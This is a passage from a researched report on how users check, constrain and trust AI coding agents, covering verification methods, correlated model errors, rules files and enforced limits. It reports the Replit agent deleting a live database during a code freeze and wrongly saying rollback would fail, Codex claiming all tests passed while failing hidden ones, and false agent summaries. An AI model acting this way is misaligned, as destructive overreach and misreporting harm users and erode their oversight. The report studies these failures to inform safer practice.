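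In this calculation, early errors also have a larger immediate effect. The false report raises the expected share of false reports from 2.9% to 14.1% if it comes first, but from 1.1% to 2.6% if it comes after the fifteen accurate ones. The user ends up with the same belief in either order. If two people have seen the same record and the one who saw the error first still trusts the agent less, this simple model cannot justify the difference.

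The low bets in the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues may also have been rational. At the rates in the example, it would take 71 accurate reports to offset five false ones in a row, and participants saw only 45 normal answers afterward. The clearest mistake in all these experiments is in the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, where people abandoned a model's forecasts for others that they had seen do worse. People can lose trust in an agent without making this mistake. A user who expects 14% of an agent's reports to be false may still do best to keep the agent and check its reports.

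The calculation assumes that the user can tell whether each report is true. If the user catches only half of the false ones, a report that seems accurate is weaker evidence, and recovery takes 30 reports instead of 15. A user who doesn't check learns nothing from a long run of confident reports. If the user stops giving the agent work, there is no new evidence, so the distrust can last indefinitely, even if the agent was careful and the false report was bad luck. The calculation also treats all false reports alike, although a miscounted to-do list is a much smaller problem than a lost database.

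It also leaves out new model versions. Suppose the maker releases one right after the false report, and the user thinks there is a 50% chance that it behaves just like the old version. If it doesn't, the user's original 90% and 10% estimates apply again. The release then lowers the chance that the agent is careless from 69% to 39%, about as much as six accurate reports would. A release can also reduce trust that an agent has earned. After fifteen accurate reports and no false ones, the same release raises the chance of carelessness from under 1% to about 5%.

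This explains part of the result from Pareek and colleagues, because people who hear of an update have good reason to give less weight to old errors. But forgetting those errors entirely would only return trust to its starting level. The participants' trust rose above that level, perhaps because they expected the updated AI to be better than the original, although its accuracy had only returned to 80%.

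## How do users check AI work that they doubt?

Developers who use agents check the work mostly by looking at it themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 agent users and found that 63% compare the output with the requirements and 56% inspect the code changes. Fewer rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

A check can reveal an error only if the error would change the check's result. Every common check misses some kinds of error, so even a diligent user can miss a fault. The table lists eight checks very roughly in order of effort, although running a program may take seconds when reading it would take hours.

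| Check | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's summary | Misunderstood requests | False claims about the work |
| Reading the changes line by line | Unwanted changes, wrong logic | Errors in plausible or unfamiliar code |
| Running the program | Crashes, visibly wrong results | Errors on inputs nobody tried |
| Writing tests | Errors in the cases tested | Untested cases, wrong expected answers |
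| Tracing sources | Invented or misquoted sources | Sources the assistant left out |
| Asking the same question again | Errors that vary between answers | Errors the model makes every time |
| Asking a second model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors both models make |
| Asking a colleague | Wrong assumptions, missing context | Whatever the colleague has no time to read |

### Reading the plan, the summary and the code

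Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, about how they supervise agents. Several judged the finished work by the plan the agent had written beforehand, as though the agent had followed it. Developers can catch a misunderstood request by reading the plan, while it is still easy to fix, but the plan can't show what the agent did afterwards. The agent's summary should show that, but many of these summaries contain false claims.

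Other developers skim the code. One looks over the name and inputs of every function before uploading the code, and asks the agent about any functions that seem unnecessary. This finds unnecessary functions but misses a wrong line inside a function with a sensible name.

Reading every line of an agent's code catches more mistakes than quicker checks do. One developer does it because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code works. But it is slow, and another developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. When the agent fixes one problem, it may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to start reading again.

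The amount of code also makes checking harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner who reported that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At ten seconds a line, 10,000 lines take about 28 hours to read. In the survey of agent users, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up.

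More time would not solve everything, since 51% of the respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit," but someone so new to a language can't check much beyond that.

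### Running the program

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, gave 76 people, mostly students in software engineering courses, a programming task with a 25-minute limit. Sixty-two could use AI assistants and 14 could not. Afterward, the participants watched recordings of their screens, divided them into intervals, and labeled what they had been doing and why. The share of intervals spent running code was about 10 percentage points higher among AI users than among the others, and the share spent reading was about 15 points lower. On the Python task, AI users often pasted in the assistant's code, ran it, and moved on if it worked.

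The comparison is imperfect because the people without AI rarely or never used it for programming, so they may have worked differently anyway. But the task results show how much this kind of check can miss. Of the 62 AI users, 32 finished every part and only 10 got every part right, so at least 22 finished with something wrong, either because they hadn't noticed or because they had no time left to fix it.

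Wu and colleagues describe a "trust but verify" pattern in how people worked with AI, but the recurring sequence they give for it has no checking step: users understand the context, implement code and then design new code. The evidence for "verify" comes mainly from interviews with 14 of the participants. One searched Google for a link that ChatGPT had already given correctly, saying this was "not about whether it's wrong" but about being sure. Another preferred to write part of the code themselves because that made it easier to verify. A third assumed that ChatGPT was always right and that any wrong output came from a bad prompt, which is closer to trust without verification.

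### Tests written by the same AI

A test runs the program on some input and compares the result with an expected answer. It can miss a fault if the input doesn't trigger the fault or if the expected answer is also wrong.

Some developers in the interviews treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are much quicker to review than code. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured what they wanted. That condition may well not hold, especially when the agent also writes the tests.

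*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured whether language models write less effective tests when they can see the faulty program they wrote earlier. The researchers had five models write short programs and kept only those with faults that were hard to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one containing only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new one. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose difficult faults and used mostly small or inexpensive models. The comparison is still fair because both sets of tests faced the same faults.

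The tests written from the description alone ran 96% to 99% of the lines of code on average, depending on the model, but missed about three quarters of the faults. So although the coverage figure Meiklejohn asked his agent for is useful for finding code that no test runs, high coverage is poor evidence that the tests would detect a fault.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) explains how buggy code can mislead a model that writes tests for it. In one example, a function should report whether two pieces of text are the same, but it answers "no" if the same letters are stored in two different types of object. The model treats this behavior as intended and writes a test that expects "no." The test passes, but if a developer later fixes the function, the test will fail and it will look as though the fix broke something.

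In the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, showing the model a description of the task alongside the code improved detection by only about 2 percentage points over showing the code alone. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that they had to remove the faulty code from the prompt entirely. A user can therefore get more useful tests by asking an agent to write them from the requirements in a new session, before it sees the code. Even then, somebody has to check the expected answers. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received both a specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

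### Work that nobody can run

A lawyer can quickly check whether a case that an assistant cites exists, but has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. Neither step reveals a more important case that the assistant left out. Similarly, a clinician who reads an AI-written note of a visit may notice a symptom that the patient never mentioned, but the note contains no sign of a symptom that the assistant left out.

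For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people, including four working professionals, who regularly used AI for programming, writing, learning and finding information. Participants checked important work more closely, and checked less when they were rushed or when the AI had been doing well. One participant found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist. The discovery "snapped me out of it," the participant said, and was a reminder to verify things. Tracing one source was enough to expose the error, but this participant had evidently been accepting answers without doing so.

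Ferris and Bonilla describe a healthcare practice where an operator with no formal software training had agents build a system for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. She couldn't usefully read the code, so she tried each change in a private copy of the system before approving its release. This worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended, but it couldn't show whether a backup was usable or an audit had run to the end. For those, she depended on automated checks that agents had written.

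### Asking again, or asking another model

Users can ask the same question again with almost no effort. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. Answers that change each time are a reason for suspicion, but a consistent answer may still be a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that taking the most common answer can make things worse by discarding a rare correct answer in favor of a shared error.

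A second model should check work more independently than the model that produced it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives two agents the same prompt and has more confidence when their answers are similar. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the two often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

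Suppose a user asks two models the same 1,000 questions, each model gets 200 wrong, and the user accepts an answer only when the models agree.

| How the models' errors are related | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40 | 13 | 653 | 2.0% |
| They share 60% of wrong answers when both are wrong | 40 | 24 | 664 | 3.6% |
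| They also tend to fail on the same questions | 120 | 72 | 792 | 9.1% |

The 120 in the last row is made up for illustration. With one model, 20% of the answers would be wrong, so a second model helps in every row. But accepted answers are wrong more than four times as often in the last row as in the first, even though the models agree more often, which gives the user more reason to feel reassured.

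Disagreement between the models is more informative than agreement. In the last row, the models disagree on 208 questions, and the first model is wrong on 128 of them. A second model can therefore help users find errors if they investigate disagreements and don't assume that an answer is correct because both models gave it.

The choice of second model also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the times at least one of them is wrong. This share is about 0.04 in the first row of the table and 0.26 in the last. For four real pairs of models, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 on a set of science questions, so some second opinions are nearly independent and others are less independent than in the last row.

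The problem extends to judgments without a clear right answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings that are themselves subjective, had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical pairs of models from different companies. A recruiter who doubts one model's rating may therefore get much the same misjudgment from another.

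A second model that reviews code instead of answering afresh can "correct" code that was right, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts the errors a reviewing model introduces as well as those it fixes. If a reviewer from another company does better than the original model, that may be because it is a better reviewer, not because it is independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares outside reviewers with a model reviewing its own work, but acknowledges that its design can't separate these two explanations.

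People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and forecasting is very different from code review. Still, the result is a good reason to ask a colleague about important work, as long as the colleague doesn't rely on the same assistant for the answer.

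### Checks that reassure without detecting

A check becomes a ritual when the user keeps doing it and feels reassured, even though it could not have found the fault. To test how often this happens, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the built-in checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

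After the warning, participants made at least one additional check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault and a recorded result, but they fixed the fault in only 28. In 23 tasks their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 they produced evidence that could expose the fault, though in five of those they didn't realize what it meant.

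One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible-looking test with a canceled charge might not reveal the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to go back to the requirements and ask what could be wrong.

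Participants seldom realized they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Automated checks can become rituals too. At the healthcare practice, several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running, and no one received a warning. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 90 of 100 checks ran and all 90 passed, it would show 100%. One monitor misclassified long-running jobs as failures and disrupted the system by repeatedly trying to repair them.

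The operator responded by having known failures recreated and confirming that the corresponding checks detected them. This exposes checks that can never fail, but only for faults that somebody has thought of. She also had separate agents review the code without seeing the conversation in which it was written. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that these agents may have missed the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, because they all ran on Claude models.

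### Time spent checking

*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a study from before coding agents, in which programmers using Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Copilot suggested code while the programmer wrote, so that figure is a poor guide to how long it takes to check an agent's changes across many files.

Longer checking is associated with better results, up to a point. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent making the repair. But participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% compared with 43%), which would fit with stopping to read and think.

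Checking the right things seems to matter more than making additional checks. In one experiment, participants saw how well their solutions had done after three tasks. They fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the second half, up from 28% in the first, although they made extra checks in about the same share of tasks. More of their checks addressed the requirements, and they were better at recognizing a fault when the evidence showed one. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

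The extra care after a failure may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after one where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, people relax far too quickly, since one correct task is weak evidence about the next.

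## Why do users repeat and pile up instructions, and does it help?

Besides checking an agent's work for mistakes, many users try to prevent the next one by writing a rule. If the agent breaks the rule, they write it again, perhaps in capitals, in a second file or at the start of every prompt.

In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experienced programmers who use rules files. One had written in several places in his file that the agent should reach the database only through a library that translates between program objects and database tables. The agent still tried to query the database directly. Another found that when a rules file gets "too bloated," the agent starts applying rules where it shouldn't. Some admitted that they kept adding rules without revising the old ones.

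Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, surveyed 99 developers who write rules for AI code editors such as Cursor. Of these, 78% said that AI errors prompt them to change their rules, and 48% said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. But in the histories of 83 open-source projects, only 32 of the 504 rule changes with a clear reason corrected an AI error, while more than half extended the rules to new parts of the project or supplied background. Both findings can be true, because a developer who corrects one error and makes ten other changes would still report correcting errors. Developers who add a rule in annoyance may also not record why. Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a new rule and only 7 edited an old one.

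### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes, but the agent deleted his live production database.

According to SFist (2025), Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation even if it isn't the real one. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident database, describes the data loss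 as permanent, which seems to be a mistake.

The Stack quotes Lemkin asking how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database." He also wrote that he would never trust Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, so that an agent working on an app could not touch its live data. Fortune also lists improvements to rollback and a "planning-only" mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware adds that a declared code freeze should hold in future. Previously, the freeze had apparently been only an instruction, which the agent could disregard like any other.

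### What rules files contain

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) searched 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects for rules files and found a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in 26% of them. A project's rules had a median length of 818 words, but a tenth of the projects had more than 3,000. About 78% of projects prohibited something, but prohibitions made up only 16% of a project's instructions on average, and plain commands were more common.

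Half the projects had a rule about verifying work before the agent declares it done, which made this the most common specific subject. Such rules guard against false completion reports, which evidently worry many developers. But not every rule came from a disappointment, since a third of the projects' rules files showed signs that a tool or an AI had helped write them, or that the text came from elsewhere. The counts are also rough, because AI models sorted the instructions by subject and a human reviewer disagreed with them about half the time.

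### Why the files grow

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's life, and the median file ended with 39.

Chakrabarti argues that rules pile up because adding one is easy, while deleting one safely requires knowing what it was for. If nobody remembers, deleting the rule to see whether anything goes wrong is an unreliable test, because two rules may prevent the same mistake. Deleting either one then seems harmless, but deleting both brings the mistake back. To exclude this possibility for 39 rules, the maintainer would have to test every possible subset, of which there are about 550 billion.

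Most instructions stay until someone rewrites the whole file. About two thirds of deleted instructions were removed in a commit that cut at least three quarters of the file. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through such a rewrite, instructions then accumulated faster than before. Outside these rewrites, older instructions were less likely to be deleted. This fits the idea that maintainers forget why they added them. The alternative explanation, that bad instructions are deleted early and good ones stay, fit the data poorly.

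Fewer than 1% of the instructions recorded why someone had added them, though Zarzycki counted reasons of any kind and found them in 26% of instructions. A small experiment suggests that recording reasons is worthwhile. An AI model pruned eleven real rules files, with or without notes on why each rule was there. Other models then judged how often an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, followed the instructions relevant to its tasks.

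| Rules file | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without notes | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with notes | 92 | 44.2% |

Cutting three quarters of the instruction file made compliance worse, presumably because some of the deleted rules still mattered. Pruning with notes produced the highest compliance, but only by two points over leaving the file alone, so a long file is not necessarily a mistake.

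### Do agents follow written rules?

Agents follow written rules often but not reliably. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a deliberately trivial rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The agent had to begin every new or changed function with a certain comment. Without the rule, it never wrote the comment. With the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 68% of functions in the standard setup, Claude Opus 4.6 in 55%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 82%. The Opus 4.7 figure comes from a later version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so the higher rate may not be due entirely to the newer model.

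Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines, moving the rule within the file, and adding a contradictory instruction in a second file each had no detectable effect on how often Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule. The task mattered much more. Sonnet complied in 45% of functions when it revised an existing sidebar and in 71% when it built a new dashboard.

Cai and colleagues found that compliance with 160 rules in real projects rose from 49% in the commits before someone added or changed each rule to 72% afterward. The rules probably don't account for the whole rise. Developers tend to write a rule just after something has gone wrong, when compliance may be unusually low, and they may fix the code at the same time.

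Even when agents follow a rules file, their work doesn't necessarily improve. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. On 138 tasks from projects with rules files, the developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, and files written by AI lowered it by about 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the AI-written files raised costs by more than 20%. The agents mostly followed the instructions. For example, they used one Python tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

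This result is less negative than it sounds, because a task counted as solved if it passed its tests. Those tests don't measure what a user wants from an instruction like "never upload code without asking".

Following a rule can also do harm. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four more recent agents a one-page rules file that told them to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, added the safeguard where the task hadn't asked for it. It scored 68% on hidden tests with the file and 99% without it. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores barely changed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but it was failing more than half of the hidden tests.

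### Fifty rules at once

A model may also be unable to follow every rule in a long list at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having them write a business report containing up to 500 required words. With all 500 required, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68%. When a model missed a word, it usually left it out completely instead of using the wrong form. With 150 to 200 required words, models favored those near the top of the list.

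Newer models do far better on this test. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, repeated it in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Several models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000.

But including a required word in a report is much easier than still following, late in a long session, an instruction not to touch the production database. Opus 4.7 handled 500 required words without trouble, yet left McMillan's single comment out of 18% of functions.

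Users also care whether an agent follows all their rules, which is harder than following most of them. Vasileva observes in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that models often handle single constraints well, but that it is much less clear how they do when they must satisfy many together. If an agent has a 98% chance of following each of 50 rules, independently of the others, its chance of following all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

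| Number of rules | Each followed 95% of the time | Each followed 98% of the time | Each followed 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 90% |

An agent with a 98% chance of following each of its 50 rules in a session breaks one per session on average. Its user will see a broken rule in most sessions and may conclude that the agent ignores the instruction file, even though it follows nearly all the rules.

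Assuming that failures are independent is a simplification, because they can cluster in long sessions or difficult tasks. If an agent follows every rule in 90% of sessions and only 80% of the rules in the others, its average is still 98%, but 90% of its sessions are flawless. At the other extreme, the agent could average 98% by breaking exactly one rule in every session, a different one each time, and have no flawless sessions.

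Two rules can also conflict, as in Dhuri's file, and the agent may then be unable to follow both. And many rules don't apply in a given session, since an agent that only edits a help page can't break a rule about database changes. The 36% is therefore useful mainly as a warning that a high success rate on each rule doesn't guarantee a session with no broken rules.

### When repeating a rule helps

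Repeating a rule makes the most sense in a long session, because as the session goes on, the rules file becomes a smaller share of the text the model is working from.

In McMillan's main experiment, the odds of compliance fell by about 6% with each additional function the agent wrote. The fall was sometimes much steeper. When the agent built the dashboard, it added the comment to 98% of the first few functions in one type of file, but to only 14% of those written late in the session. Another task showed no steady decline, and McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. Still, a user who sees compliance fall like this has good reason to restate an important rule partway through, or to start a new session so that the agent rereads the file.

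Repeating a rule at the point where it applies may also help. Ma and colleagues built a tool called Zoro that attaches the relevant rules to each step of an agent's plan. On nine programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent followed 51% of the rules when they appeared only in the rules file and 68% when Zoro also put them in the plan. Zoro rewrote the plan in more detail as well, so repetition may not explain the whole improvement.

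Writing the same rule twice in one file is less likely to help. McMillan didn't test duplicates, but if a rule's position makes no detectable difference, a second copy further down probably adds little. The two copies can also end up conflicting if the user edits one and forgets the other.

Repetition also doesn't fix a badly written rule. Ma and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came from ambiguities and loopholes, where the agent satisfied the wording but not the intention. In their study of 12 users, 13 rules that the agent misapplied in the first task came up again in the second. After the users revised those rules, the agent applied 12 of them correctly. It might have applied some correctly without the revisions, but the result suggests rewriting a broken rule before repeating it. More emphasis, such as capitals, could even make matters worse if the agent already applies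 a rule too readily, as Codex did in Dhuri's test, where it lost a third of its score as a result.

### From written rules to enforced limits

If an agent keeps breaking an important rule, the user can have software enforce it. The full version of Zoro blocks the agent from marking a step as complete until it has submitted evidence that it followed the strict rules for that step. This raised the share of rules followed from 68% to 80%. Compliance with rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before a destructive action, rose from 35% to 87%, the largest gain over an ordinary rules file. The whole system used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for). Enforcement is also incomplete, because the agent supplies the evidence itself.

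Dhuri tested a stricter limit, a filter that blocked forbidden requests before they reached a simulated online service. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 runs, and the filter blocked every one. In 45 runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7. A setup mistake prevented Dhuri from testing whether the rules file made a difference without the filter. But because agents rarely attempted forbidden requests, a user with only a written rule could believe for a long time that it worked, even if it didn't.

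The most direct way to limit an agent is to restrict its access. An agent without credentials for the production database can't delete it, even if it ignores its instructions. But the user must then make legitimate changes to that database by hand or through a separate process.

Automatic checks are better for rules that the agent may need to break temporarily. It is fine for tests to fail while an agent is halfway through a change, as long as software blocks the merge until they pass. The user has to set up such a check carefully, since Meiklejohn's agent was able to merge its work before his checks had run.

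Backups limit the damage when all other safeguards fail, provided the agent can't delete them too. Users should also practice restoring one before they need it. Lemkin found out only during the incident that he could recover his data, after the agent had told him a rollback would not work.

Software can't enforce an instruction such as "keep the code simple," so most users will still need a rules file. Suppose a user has 50 rules, each followed 98% of the time, and has software fully enforce 10 of them. If violations are independent, the share of sessions with no violations rises only from 36% to 45%. But if those 10 rules are the ones that protect data and passwords, the remaining violations will mostly be annoyances.

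## Which work do users take back from AI?

If checks and rules don't make an agent dependable enough for a task, a user can stop giving it that task. Developers rarely take back all their work, and when they keep a task for themselves, they often do so for reasons other than distrust.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of the 203 agent users said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. Other reasons were wanting to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill (51%) and finding that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself (38%). Only the last reason clearly reflects badly on the agent. "Faster or easier" may often refer to tiny jobs, such as fixing a typo, which take longer to describe than to do.

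Before agents were common, developers complained more about the tools. In a survey of 410 developers that Liang, Yang and Myers published in 2024, the main reasons for not using AI programming assistants were that the assistants' code did not meet certain requirements and that they were hard to control. That survey asked why developers don't use assistants, while the newer one asked people who already use agents why they sometimes don't, so the different answers are only weak evidence that the tools have improved.

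### When does taking work back save time?

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, while asking an agent to do it takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 15. The result has a 30% chance of being wrong, and repairing it takes 40 minutes. Delegating with a check therefore takes 32 minutes on average (5 + 15 + 0.3 × 40). If the user skips the check, a wrong result goes unnoticed and takes up 200 minutes later, so delegating takes 65 minutes on average (5 + 0.3 × 200), which is longer than doing the task by hand.

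| Failure rate | Time to check | By hand | Delegate and check | Delegate unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 minutes | 60 | 32 | 65 |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 60 | 52 | 165 |
| 30% | 30 minutes | 60 | 47 | 65 |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 60 | 67 | 165 |

Taking the task back saves time only in the last row, where the agent usually fails and the check is slow. With a 15-minute check, even using an agent that failed every time would take no longer than doing the task by hand. With a 30-minute check, taking the task back saves time once the failure rate exceeds 62.5%. Skipping the check is the fastest option only if the agent fails less than about 9% of the time when a check takes 15 minutes, or less than about 19% when it takes 30.

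These figures assume that the check finds every failure. In the first row, if it found only 40%, delegating with a check would take 61 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing the task by hand. Such a low rate is realistic, since participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of the hidden faults. The figures also assume that people make no mistakes of their own. A 10% chance of the same 200-minute loss would raise the average time for working by hand from 60 minutes to 80.

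Users decide which work to take back based on how often they think the AI fails, and they may be wrong. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time and checking its work takes 30 minutes, but after a bad week a user believes it fails 80% of the time. The user takes the task back, loses 13 minutes each time, and gets no new evidence to correct the estimate.

Limiting the damage from a failure can make delegation worthwhile again even if the agent doesn't improve. If a backup cut the time lost to an unnoticed failure from 200 minutes to 50, delegating without a check would take only 20 minutes on average. Many developers seem to want this kind of protection. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that when developers were asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

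### Which tasks do developers keep?

Developers are especially reluctant to use AI for deployment (putting a new version of a program into service). Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 76% don't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, but that percentage counts only the 25,349 respondents who ruled out at least one task. Adding up the published answers for each task gives lower figures.

| Task | Won't use AI, as reported | Won't use AI, of all who answered |
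|---|---|---|
| Deployment and monitoring | 76% | 65% |
| Project planning | 69% | 59% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 59% | 50% |
| Testing code | 44% | 37% |
| Writing code | 29% | 24% |
| Searching for answers | 20% | 16% |

The 16% who won't use AI to search for answers match the share of respondents who neither used AI nor planned to, so they are probably mostly people who refuse AI altogether. The much higher figures for deployment and planning must include many people who use AI for other things. Some of them had never given AI those tasks, but the table counts them together with people who took the work back.

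Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) shows a similar pattern in what developers use AI for. 67% generate code in familiar areas and 61% debug with AI, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Part of the gap may reflect that many developers don't run live systems. Still, deployment is a natural task for developers to keep for themselves, because a failure can be expensive and they may not be able to check the result until it has affected customers.

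For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed another 99. From the written survey answers, they counted how many people described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
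| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

The researchers recruited survey respondents through AI projects on GitHub, so these doubts come from people who mostly like the technology. On average, respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6. The counts date from August to October 2025, and those for complex tasks are probably the most outdated. One respondent had already noticed that new models could handle larger tasks than models from a few months earlier.

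Some developers Huang and colleagues observed kept control by handing over work in small pieces. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the unfamiliar program fit together. He was annoyed when it changed a file he was editing.

### Keeping the decision

Developers often let AI do a task but keep the right to approve the result. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They sorted 1,535 answers by the most autonomy each answer would allow AI.

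In 74% of the answers, AI could at most do work that the developer had to approve before it took effect. In 10%, AI could go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and in 16% it could work with little or no human involvement. The typical answer let AI do coding, testing and infrastructure work subject to approval, but only make suggestions on design, planning and work with other people. Many developers wanted no AI at all in mentoring.

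Choudhuri and colleagues also had developers rate how they felt about each task. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work, even if they could approve it afterward. Those who identified more with a task were less likely to let AI decide without their approval. But developers were more willing to let AI make the decisions on mentally demanding tasks. One developer loved coding but wrote that there was "simply too much work to do" to keep doing it personally.

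These effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in accountability or identification lowered the relevant odds by about a fifth, and the same increase in demand raised them by a fifth. The value developers placed on a task made no detectable difference.

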